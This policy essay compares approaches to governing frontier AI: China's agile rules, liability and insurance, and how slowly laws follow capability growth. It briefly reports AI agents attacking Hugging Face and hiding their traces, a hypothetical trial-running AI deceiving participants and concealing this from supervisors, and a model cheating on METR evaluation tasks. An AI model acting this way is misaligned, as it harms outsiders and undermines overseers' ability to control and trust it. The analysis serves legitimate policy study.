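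Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for standards on how AI companies organise their safety work, and for more investment in control, meaning methods that limit what an agent can do even if it is misaligned. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Existing law may not be enough to make companies adopt these methods. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to the law to make companies liable for what their systems do.

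They think the incidents also support their claim that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it does serious harm. The agents were still bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted strongly to fairly small damage. That is real evidence for waiting, but it comes from agents that were easy to catch. More capable agents may hide better, and Congress has not yet acted on the warning.

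Ben Lorica, a technology commentator, is another supporter whose position has shifted. He normally prefers to apply existing laws industry by industry, but in November he backed security requirements for training, mandatory reports of serious incidents inside companies, and access for independent evaluators (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). He remained sceptical of a ban on recursive self-improvement, because nobody has settled whether such a ban would cover a programmer who uses an AI assistant to improve a training system.

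Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly to get early warning of its effects. They still expect highly capable models to be widely available and want resilience to be the central defence. Their remaining disagreement with supporters of binding checks is mostly about whether an agency should be able to stop a release.

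### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that relying on existing law has its own drawback. Governments build up "regulatory debt" when they apply laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones. This resembles "technical debt" in software, which builds up when programmers take shortcuts to finish on time. Each new feature then becomes harder to add until they rebuild the foundations.

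Their main example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. No law set out when the government could block a model, so outsiders had no clear standard for judging the decision. Some opponents of regulation also disliked the decision. In the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026), Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer argued that even people who disagree with Anthropic's views on regulation should object to the escalation of government intervention.

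Chilson and Thierer want less intervention. Ramzanali and Lenhart instead want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that laws covering only a few frontier developers may be necessary now but would not address older problems, such as the power of the large technology companies that supply the data and computers used for AI.

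The objection weakens the claim that existing law is enough. An employment regulator can investigate a hiring tool and a medical regulator can examine a diagnostic aid, but neither is responsible for an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test. The objection does not defeat the case for regulating uses, because Congress could also reduce the debt by updating the laws on hiring, medicine and banking.

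## The case for quick, provisional rules made with industry

Supporters of agile governance assume that officials will get some things wrong about large models, so they want rules that keep the mistakes small and easy to correct. A government that could easily drop a mistaken rule would have much less reason to wait for evidence before making one.

Xue Lan, one of the main architects of this approach in China, explained it in April 2026 at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill. The transcript is in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Xue wants regulators to act quickly even if a rule has gaps, because they can update it later. He wants them to work with companies on the risks instead of playing cat and mouse with them. He would also avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for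 clear danger to public interests".

Xue still thinks governments have to make laws and regulatory frameworks cautiously, as he said in a July 2026 interview translated by Pekingnology. In China, general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information change slowly, and agencies supplement them with quick rules for particular technologies. They issued rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. In April 2026 they added provisional rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. According to a University of Cologne blog post, these rules treat emotional dependence as a distinct risk. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) defends this series of targeted rules as a way to keep pace with the technology.

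The case for working with companies rests on what Xue calls mutual ignorance, since regulators cannot get answers from companies that don't have them either. *Dealing with Challenges of Uncertainty* (Jia, Zhao and Fu, 2023) presents agile governance as a third way between self-regulation and conventional supervision, in which officials and companies learn together, experts review one another's work and regulators revise the rules after feedback.

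Leaving gaps in a rule is reasonable when the harm can be reversed, but revising the rule later cannot undo the release of a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. Xue's exception for clear danger helps only if somebody recognises the danger in time.

### How China wrote its 2023 rules

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft measures on generative AI and gave the public until 10 May to comment. The draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required companies to ensure that everything their models generated was "true and accurate" and to guarantee the accuracy of their training data.

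In 2023 nobody knew how to build a language model that met the first requirement. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, report that companies and lawyers also doubted that developers could meet the second, since they train models on text from the open internet. Firms that built on open-source models had a further problem, because the original developers often had not disclosed their training data. Seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring security assessments only for services that could actually influence public opinion or mobilise people, rather than for every service.

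Regulators accepted much of this criticism in the final version, the Interim Measures. The table compares the draft with AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
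| Training data | Companies ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Banned content | Companies filter it and retrain the model within three months | Companies stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | All services, before public launch | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
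| Users' identity | Companies require real names | Companies sign a service agreement with registered users |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, but no fines |

The July text also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This may just have clarified the draft, since Sun and Zeng read its Chinese wording as already covering only public services. Dropping the real-name clause may not have changed much either, because the clause referred to a duty under the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force.

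A few duties became stricter. Besides having to report banned content, companies now had to give inspectors technical and data support. The CAC could also have other agencies block foreign services that broke the rules.

Officials produced the Interim Measures much faster than a law from the National People's Congress, which can take several years. Sun and Zeng's comparison of the draft and final texts, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, reports that the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. Seven agencies issued it in July, and it took effect on 15 August. In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang (2025) count three months for the whole process, including the first draft. But three months passed between the published draft and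 the final text, so officials must have started earlier.

The consultation worked well where the CAC had demanded the impossible, because companies knew what they could not do and officials found out within weeks. Dropping the ban on profiling is harder to justify, since a company can choose not to profile its users. Regulators also learn mainly about expensive duties from such company comments, and little about dangers that the companies have never looked for.

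Zou and Zhang explain that Chinese lawmakers often use interim measures to test an approach before they write a higher-level law. But the July text has no expiry date and does not require anyone to review it, so the word "interim" does not guarantee a revision.

### Other ways to keep rules provisional

Expiry and review dates are the simplest remedy for that weakness. Under a sunset clause, a law lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires officials to reconsider the law, which stays in force in the meantime, as with the yearly review of size limits in Anthropic's framework. If the legislature is deadlocked, a bad rule with only a review clause stays in place. A sunset clause avoids that problem, but a deadlock then ends good rules too, and companies that dislike a good rule need only block its renewal.

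In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try a product on a limited number of people before writing a general rule. The regulator supervises the trial and often relaxes some existing rules. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic aid on 500 patients while a doctor checks every result. Officials would then have some evidence about the aid's errors when they wrote the rule for all hospitals.

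In China, pilot projects in self-driving cars and financial AI grew into national standards, according to *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The country's latest five-year plan proposes sandboxes for emerging industries and "trigger-based" regulation, in which officials step in once a company crosses a set line. *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究* (Huang and Qin, 2026) recommends sandboxes for the unknown risks of a new technology and triggers once it has matured. Xu's *Experimentalist Governance* would add exemptions from liability, which would encourage companies to take part but could leave an injured patient without compensation.

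A sandbox suits a product with a definite use. Regulators learn much less from testing a foundation model this way, because a trial with 500 patients in one hospital cannot show what a hacker would do with the same model.

A legislature can pass a framework law with general duties and leave the details to a code of practice, which a regulator, companies and outside experts work out together and can revise without amending the law. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models. A developer does not have to sign the code, but following it is a convenient way to show that it has met its duties under the Act. The legislature still needs years to agree on the framework, so this approach saves time later, when the rules need revising.

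Recent Chinese legal writing combines several of these methods. *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence* argues that bureaucracies are naturally bad at handling uncertainty and proposes giving regulators tools to match to each type of AI. Li and Liu propose a "modular institutional toolbox" whose four parts are rules and standards, technology that helps with compliance, capacity building, and incentives to share data. Lawmakers could presumably change one part without rewriting the others.

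The main legal device proposed for these rules is a presumption of compliance. A court would presume that a company had met its duties if it had followed a recognised guideline, and whoever sued it would have to show otherwise. Changing the guideline would change what courts expect, without a vote in the legislature. But companies could end up writing the guidelines that protect them in court. According to Sun and Zeng, more than 40 organisations, including Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaomi, drafted China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI products.

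### Jiang Xiaojuan's alternative

Jiang Xiaojuan doubts that any central rule-maker, however quick, can do most of the governing. She points out that governments, companies and other bodies published more than 200 sets of AI principles between 2016 and mid-2022, with little effect on practice. She blames officials' weak incentives to govern AI and resistance from those who lose from central rules. The losers now have enough information to know how a rule will affect them, and will oppose it even if society as a whole would gain.

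She proposes "distributed governance", a network of many small communities whose members choose to follow shared rules and use technical tools to check that others do too. A group of companies might agree on a safety test for AI agents, or academic journals might adopt a common way to check papers for invented data. Companies would join to protect their reputation, attract partners and keep users who can easily switch to a rival.

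In Jiang's best example, from early 2025, new terms for Tencent's AI assistant Yuanbao gave the company a permanent, irrevocable and free licence to whatever users uploaded or generated. Users protested, and some called for a boycott. Between 1 and 5 March, Tencent revised the terms three times, apologised, and agreed not to use people's content to improve its models unless they opted in. Tencent made these changes without any government statement, and faster than even the CAC's three months.

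However, the users could read the terms, and their own rights were at stake. Someone whose bank is hacked with the help of a model may never have used that model, so they can't put pressure on its developer by cancelling a subscription. Competition could make such harm more likely if customers prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

Jiang accepts much of this. She would keep central rules against malicious uses with serious consequences, with stricter controls in areas such as finance and the military. She would also require companies to be transparent, because otherwise the public may not learn of a problem for a long time. Distributed governance is therefore best suited to visible, moderate harms to a company's own customers, where it may well work better than regulation.

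### When partners become dependants

Agile governance also relies on companies' cooperation, but officials make the final decision. That may give them little control if they get most of their information from the companies. The 2023 measures give reason for concern. The final text added three articles that promote the industry, and the six agencies that joined the CAC included the economic planning and technology ministries. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2024) concludes that the measures offer the public little protection and mainly help the industry by giving it information and coordinating its efforts.

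This criticism is too harsh on the changes that removed impossible duties, but it is fair about the profiling clause and about a process in which companies have lawyers and access to officials while the people affected have neither. Regulators could depend less on companies by publishing all comments, paying independent experts to test what companies tell them, and consulting groups that represent users. These steps take time, so agencies in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

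### The 2021 crackdown and the cost of uncertainty

Chinese regulators have also acted quickly without working with industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, a period of large investments and minimal regulation. Officials were just as lenient with online platforms until November 2020, when they stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public 48 hours before what would have been the largest such sale in history. In 2021 they fined Alibaba and Meituan a total of \$3.3 billion and opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York.

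*Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) attributes both the leniency and the severity of Chinese regulation to how information travels through the government. Top leaders have great power but little specialised knowledge. As long as they favour growth, regulators hesitate to report problems or act on them, companies lobby for lenient treatment, and censorship muffles public complaints. When the problems become a crisis, the leadership demands action and every agency rushes to comply, with little restraint from the courts.

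Kuo's interview with Xue discusses whether the crackdown was a failure of agile governance or "agility of a different kind". By Xue's own definition it was mostly a failure, because the agencies acted fast but treated companies as opponents and relied on heavy penalties. However, they could have invoked his exception for clear danger, so how his definition applies depends heavily on who decides that a danger is clear.

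Zhang's 2022 article found that the crackdown had restored some balance between innovation and regulation, but she later saw few if any benefits. In Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, which puts the companies' loss in market value at more than \$1 trillion, she said the crackdown seemed to have entrenched the largest companies and had severely damaged investors' confidence. Xue has acknowledged a similar problem. According to Geopolitechs, he said in an April 2024 speech that investors in Chinese AI think short-term partly because of worries about unstable capital-market policy. He called for governance that is "predictable" as well as agile.

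Uncertainty therefore weakens the economic argument for acting early. In the earlier example, waiting cost \$6 billion on average, while acting at once cost \$3 billion if the government could drop an unnecessary rule for free. In practice, by the time a rule is dropped, companies may have built systems to comply with it and investors may have left. The rule had an 80 percent chance of proving unnecessary, so acting early remains cheaper only if dropping the rule costs less than \$3.75 billion. Announcing review dates in advance would lower that cost, since companies could plan for them.

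### Can it work outside a one-party state?

Quick drafting does not require one-party rule. Chinese agencies moved fast in 2023 because they could issue binding rules without waiting for the legislature, and a democratic parliament can give an agency similar powers. The OECD's *Why innovation needs smarter governance not just faster tech* (2025) also promotes agile governance, and most OECD members are democracies.

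Nudges are harder to use in other countries. A Chinese company has good reason to follow a nudge from an agency that can suspend its service and seldom has to defend the decision in court, while an American company can ignore the nudge and sue. Lawsuits would slow agile governance down, but they would also limit the arbitrary decisions that made China's 2021 crackdown so costly. Democracies need that protection too, since the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its newest models without a clear legal standard. A framework law could list the harms that justify fast action and let companies appeal while a rule is in force.

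Elections create a different risk, because a new government can loosen a rule as quickly as the old one adopted it. If it wanted to please the industry, it could remove most of the protection without a vote in parliament. To limit this risk, the framework law would have to set some minimum duties that the agency cannot change.

Democracies have one advantage in agile governance, which works only if officials hear about their mistakes soon enough to correct them. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* warns that by the time the full harm of AI becomes apparent to China's top policymakers, it may be too late to reverse. A free press, independent researchers and injured people who can sue would alert a government to harm sooner, even if that government needs longer to act.

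## The case for making developers pay for harm

Lawsuits by injured people alert a government to harm, and they also give developers a reason to prevent it, because a developer that loses has to pay. Some legal scholars want to build AI governance mainly on this incentive. Officials who write safety rules have to know what makes a model safe. If developers have to pay for the harm they cause, officials can leave that question to them, and developers will use their own knowledge to find the cheapest precautions that work.

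Gabriel Weil, a law professor, defends this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Tort law lets people sue for injuries. Weil starts from the externality that developers profit from a risky model while strangers bear much of the danger. The textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates the risk. A tax can do this for carbon dioxide because officials can measure emissions and estimate the damage per tonne. But nobody can measure how much danger one more training run adds, so officials would not know what tax rate to set. Weil expects injuries from AI to be easier to trace to a particular system than a flood is to a particular power station, so he would charge developers after harm occurs.

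He also argues that rules can spread known safety practices but seldom produce new ones. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, and a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out how.

### Negligence or strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays if someone is hurt because it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which American law already imposes strict liability.

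Suppose a new safety test costs \$2 million and would prevent \$5 million of harm on average, but no other company uses it. A court might well decide that reasonable care did not require the test, so a developer liable only for negligence could skip it. Under strict liability, the developer would save money by running it. The court would also not have to decide what careful training looks like.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers negligence to strict liability because strangers also receive many of a model's benefits. If a bug-finding model prevents \$10 billion of damage and helps criminals cause \$1 billion, a strictly liable developer might owe the \$1 billion but could never collect the \$10 billion, so it might withhold the model. A court applying negligence can weigh the benefits against the harm.

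Weil would subsidise the benefits separately and still charge developers for the harm. This is tidier in theory, but officials would have to estimate the benefits, and liability was attractive because it let them leave such estimates to others.

Negligence law has the practical advantage of already applying to AI developers in the United States. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when companies publicly commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care. A voluntary promise may therefore have legal force, which may lead companies to promise less.

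### The judgment-proof problem

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so liability gives it too little incentive to prevent harms larger than its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with \$30,000 would treat an accident causing \$100,000 of harm the same as one causing \$30,000, because either would take everything they own.

In Shavell's model, $x$ is the cost of taking care, $p(x)$ the probability of an accident and $\ell$ the loss if one happens. Society wants the level of care that minimises

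$$x + p(x)\,\ell.$$

A strictly liable company with assets $y$ smaller than $\ell$, and no particular dislike of risk, minimises $x + p(x)\,y$ instead.

An example from Ramakrishnan shows how much the two can differ. A developer with \$5 billion in assets might cause a \$200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns give the cost of each programme plus the average loss.

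| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Average cost to society | Average cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$0 | 2% | \$4,000 million | \$100 million |
| Basic | \$10 million | 1% | \$2,010 million | \$60 million |
| Advanced | \$50 million | 0.5% | \$1,050 million | \$75 million |
| Comprehensive | \$200 million | 0.1% | \$400 million | \$205 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but the developer would buy the basic one.

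Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here, since a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend \$50 million to escape liability, less than the \$60 million it would otherwise face. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk the lawsuit, unless it had at least about \$30 billion in assets. Even this modest advantage depends on the economic model used, since *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care when precautions cost money.

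A developer's incentives may get worse after its first disaster. As Ramakrishnan notes, a developer expecting a ruinous judgment might gamble on an even riskier project, because only a huge profit could save the company.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, while they can still pay. Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss, when a small accident shows that a much larger one could easily have happened.

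In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer \$100,000 of harm, or \$10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing \$1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was \$2 billion, which would be divided among the hundred patients, giving each a further \$20 million.

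The example leaves out how often near misses happen. If the fault had only a one in ten chance of causing a small accident, the developer could expect to pay \$200 million for a \$2 billion risk. Multiplying the award by ten would correct this, but a \$20 billion judgment could bankrupt the company and bring back the original problem.

American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the victim's loss. This one would be 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the doctrine. Estimating the risk may be harder. An expert estimate of 0.002 percent would justify an award of only \$20 million. Weil replies that every safety policy relies on some such estimate, and that a jury has at least seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply to supporters of regulation, but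 the award would still be too unpredictable to help a developer much in choosing between safety programmes.

Weil concedes that his scheme fails if there are no near misses. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give no one grounds to sue before then. Developers might also fix the faults that lead to small lawsuits and leave the large danger untouched. The discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* suggests setting damages according to how closely those faults are linked to the large danger, which would require another estimate.

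### Insurance and bonds

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor set aside enough of its own money could not deploy the model. Because premiums start at deployment, the developer would begin paying for the risk years before any court ruled.

Shavell found that compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are, because they can then charge careful customers less. If they can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful and may take fewer precautions than it would with its own assets at stake.

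Cyber insurance is the closest test so far. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), insurers relied on questionnaires that missed how companies had actually set up their defences, and mostly based premiums on revenue or industry. Companies therefore saved little by improving their security. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* is more favourable, and credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. Insurers may be good at spreading precautions that are widely known to be useful and easy to check, but frontier AI has few of these.

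For now, many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available to American insurers on 1 January 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. Most older policies still cover such damage without mentioning it. But in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warned brokers in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked.

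New cover is available on a small scale. Among specialist insurers, Armilla offers up to \$25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to \$50 million. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised \$10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. This design at least tries to meet Shavell's condition, because the insurer monitors the agents it covers.

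None of this insurance would come close to covering a catastrophe. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has cover of up to \$300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that, \$1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case, and the \$200 billion catastrophe in the table would be more than 600 times the reported cover. Insurers are reluctant to offer more partly because they normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, and one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

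Nuclear power posed a similar problem, and the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped operators' liability and required them to insure up to the cap. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version for AI in which frontier developers alone would be strictly liable for certain catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. A cap makes the risk easier to insure and gives victims a better chance of some payment. Weil objects that the public would bear any losses above the cap, which is the part of the risk he most wants developers to take into account.

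AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make a condition of a licence. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the losses and the investors lose it. The fund exists before the accident, so the developer's bankruptcy would not empty it, but it covers only as much as investors have put in. Shavell's (2005) *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* examines letting only companies with enough assets take part, a blunter remedy that can shut out small firms whose activity would be worthwhile.

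### Pressure from customers and investors

Liability also gives a developer's business partners a reason to care about safety. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks can reward careful developers, alongside insurance. They value an investment as

$$\text{RAV} = E(X) - \lambda\,\sigma(X),$$

where RAV is its risk-adjusted value, $E(X)$ the expected return, $\sigma(X)$ a measure of how much the return might vary, and $\lambda$ the investor's dislike of risk. Take an expected return of \$100 million, a variation of \$40 million and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. The investment is then worth \$80 million. If an audit shows that the product is more predictable than investors feared and halves the variation, its value rises to \$90 million, so the developer may gladly pay for the audit.

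However, $E(X)$ includes only the investor's own returns, so damage to strangers lowers it only if somebody can make the company pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) made the same point about insurance in comments to a California working group. They argued that without liability, insurance probably won't make companies pay for the damage they cause.

Even customers who might suffer the harm themselves have limited bargaining power. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. A firm that pays \$200,000 a year and loses \$10 million through a model's error could recover at most \$200,000. Copyright claims are an exception, because the large developers promise to cover them. According to CSIS, even large companies often report accepting terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because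 so few developers sell frontier models.

### Harm that never reaches a court

A victim has to prove which model did the damage. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a hacker used a model to write malicious software, neither the victim nor the insurer may ever learn that AI was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs that connect the model to an attack, whereas a downloaded copy leaves much less evidence. Liability can therefore favour releasing a model for download, which is the riskier option.

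He would ease a different burden, proving that the developer was careless. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer negligence from that behaviour alone. A stronger version of the rule would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Either version would help families who have the chat logs, but not a company that cannot tell which model its attacker used.

Some harm is spread too thinly for individual lawsuits. If a model's error costs ten million people \$5 each, nobody will sue alone, though a class action can combine the claims. Other harm, such as election disinformation, generally gives no individual a right to compensation, and Weil accepts that tort law cannot deal with it.

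People disagree about whether developers should pay for harm caused by users. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over users' misuse if they join a private oversight scheme. This protection would encourage them to join, but the scheme would then have to replace the incentive that lawsuits had given them to stop hackers. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold a developer liable if terrorists used its downloadable model to build a biological weapon.

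Courts are also slow. Weil therefore wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, since developers respond to the liability they expect. That would help, but liability would then depend on the same slow legislatures as regulation.

The most damaging objection to liability is Ramakrishnan's argument that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer that tests for a danger creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use to show that it knew, so liability may undermine the knowledge that was supposed to be its strength. He suggests extra damages for companies that failed to look for harm or to hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors in some catastrophes, but he doubts that these would be enough. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks dangerous abilities are emerging and wants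 independent parties to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### Where the law stands

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, but formally withdrew it in July 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, remains in place and covers software and AI systems as products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Victims have to show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless, and a court can presume the defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor quoted by CSIS, expects little from the directive because it keeps the limits that made the 1985 version largely ineffective.

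By the time of Ramakrishnan's article, no US state court had clearly decided whether software is a product. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but its 2025 transparency law, SB 53, caps penalties at \$1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

The attack on Hugging Face should have been an easy case, because OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions and \$100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

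Most of the early injury suits involve chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had compressed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI on one day that November. In an earlier case against Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. A settlement can spare families years in court, but it leaves other developers without a ruling on how much care the law requires.

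## How far lawmaking lags behind model development

All four answers depend at some point on how quickly lawmakers can act, which varies widely. China's internet regulator took about four months to get from a published draft to enforceable rules on generative AI. The EU took more than five years to get from its first bill to the power to fine a model's developer.

### Two timelines

The last column of this table covers the period from when a law was proposed to when it could first be enforced. It gives an estimate of how many times the length of task that the best models can complete doubled in that period.

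| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In force | First power to enforce | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 12 or more |
| China's Interim Measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 1 |
| US executive order on AI | No public draft | October 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024; revoked January 2025 | 3.4 while in force |
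| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Never | 1.8 before the veto |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 2.7 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 5.1 |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; January 2028 for audits | 5.4 |

The Illinois proposal and signature dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. For both SB 53 and SB 315, the proposal date is when a legislator filed the bill under that number, and the text on frontier AI may have been added later.

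Version numbers would give a much lower count. OpenAI's newest model was GPT-3 when the EU's bill appeared, GPT-4o when the EU adopted it, and a GPT-5 series model in June 2026, shortly before enforcement began. But companies choose these numbers, and the step between versions can be large or small.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a more consistent measure. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon $h$ is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length $t$ falls smoothly as the task gets longer:

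$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 1, for example, a model would have a 25 percent chance of completing a twelve-hour task.

METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. If the horizon doubles every $d$ days, it doubles $T/d$ times while a law takes $T$ days. At the 131-day rate, New York's 667 days allowed 5.1 doublings. For the EU, the increase can be calculated from measured horizons. Wikwiand, a mirror of Wikipedia, lists a horizon of nine seconds for GPT-3. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours by February 2026. That is a 4,800-fold increase, or slightly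 more than twelve doublings. The EU was then still six months from being able to enforce anything against a developer.

### How fast models are changing now

The pace has since increased. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although some of these were variants of one family. Two days later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

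Prices are falling even faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, when the Illinois bill number had just been assigned, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. An ability that only a few rich companies can offer when legislators start drafting a law may be cheap and widespread by the time the law applies.

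Researchers disagree about how much the horizon figures mean, but the doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The longest horizons are the least certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

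Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range after GPT-4, so counting doublings exaggerates their progress in those years.

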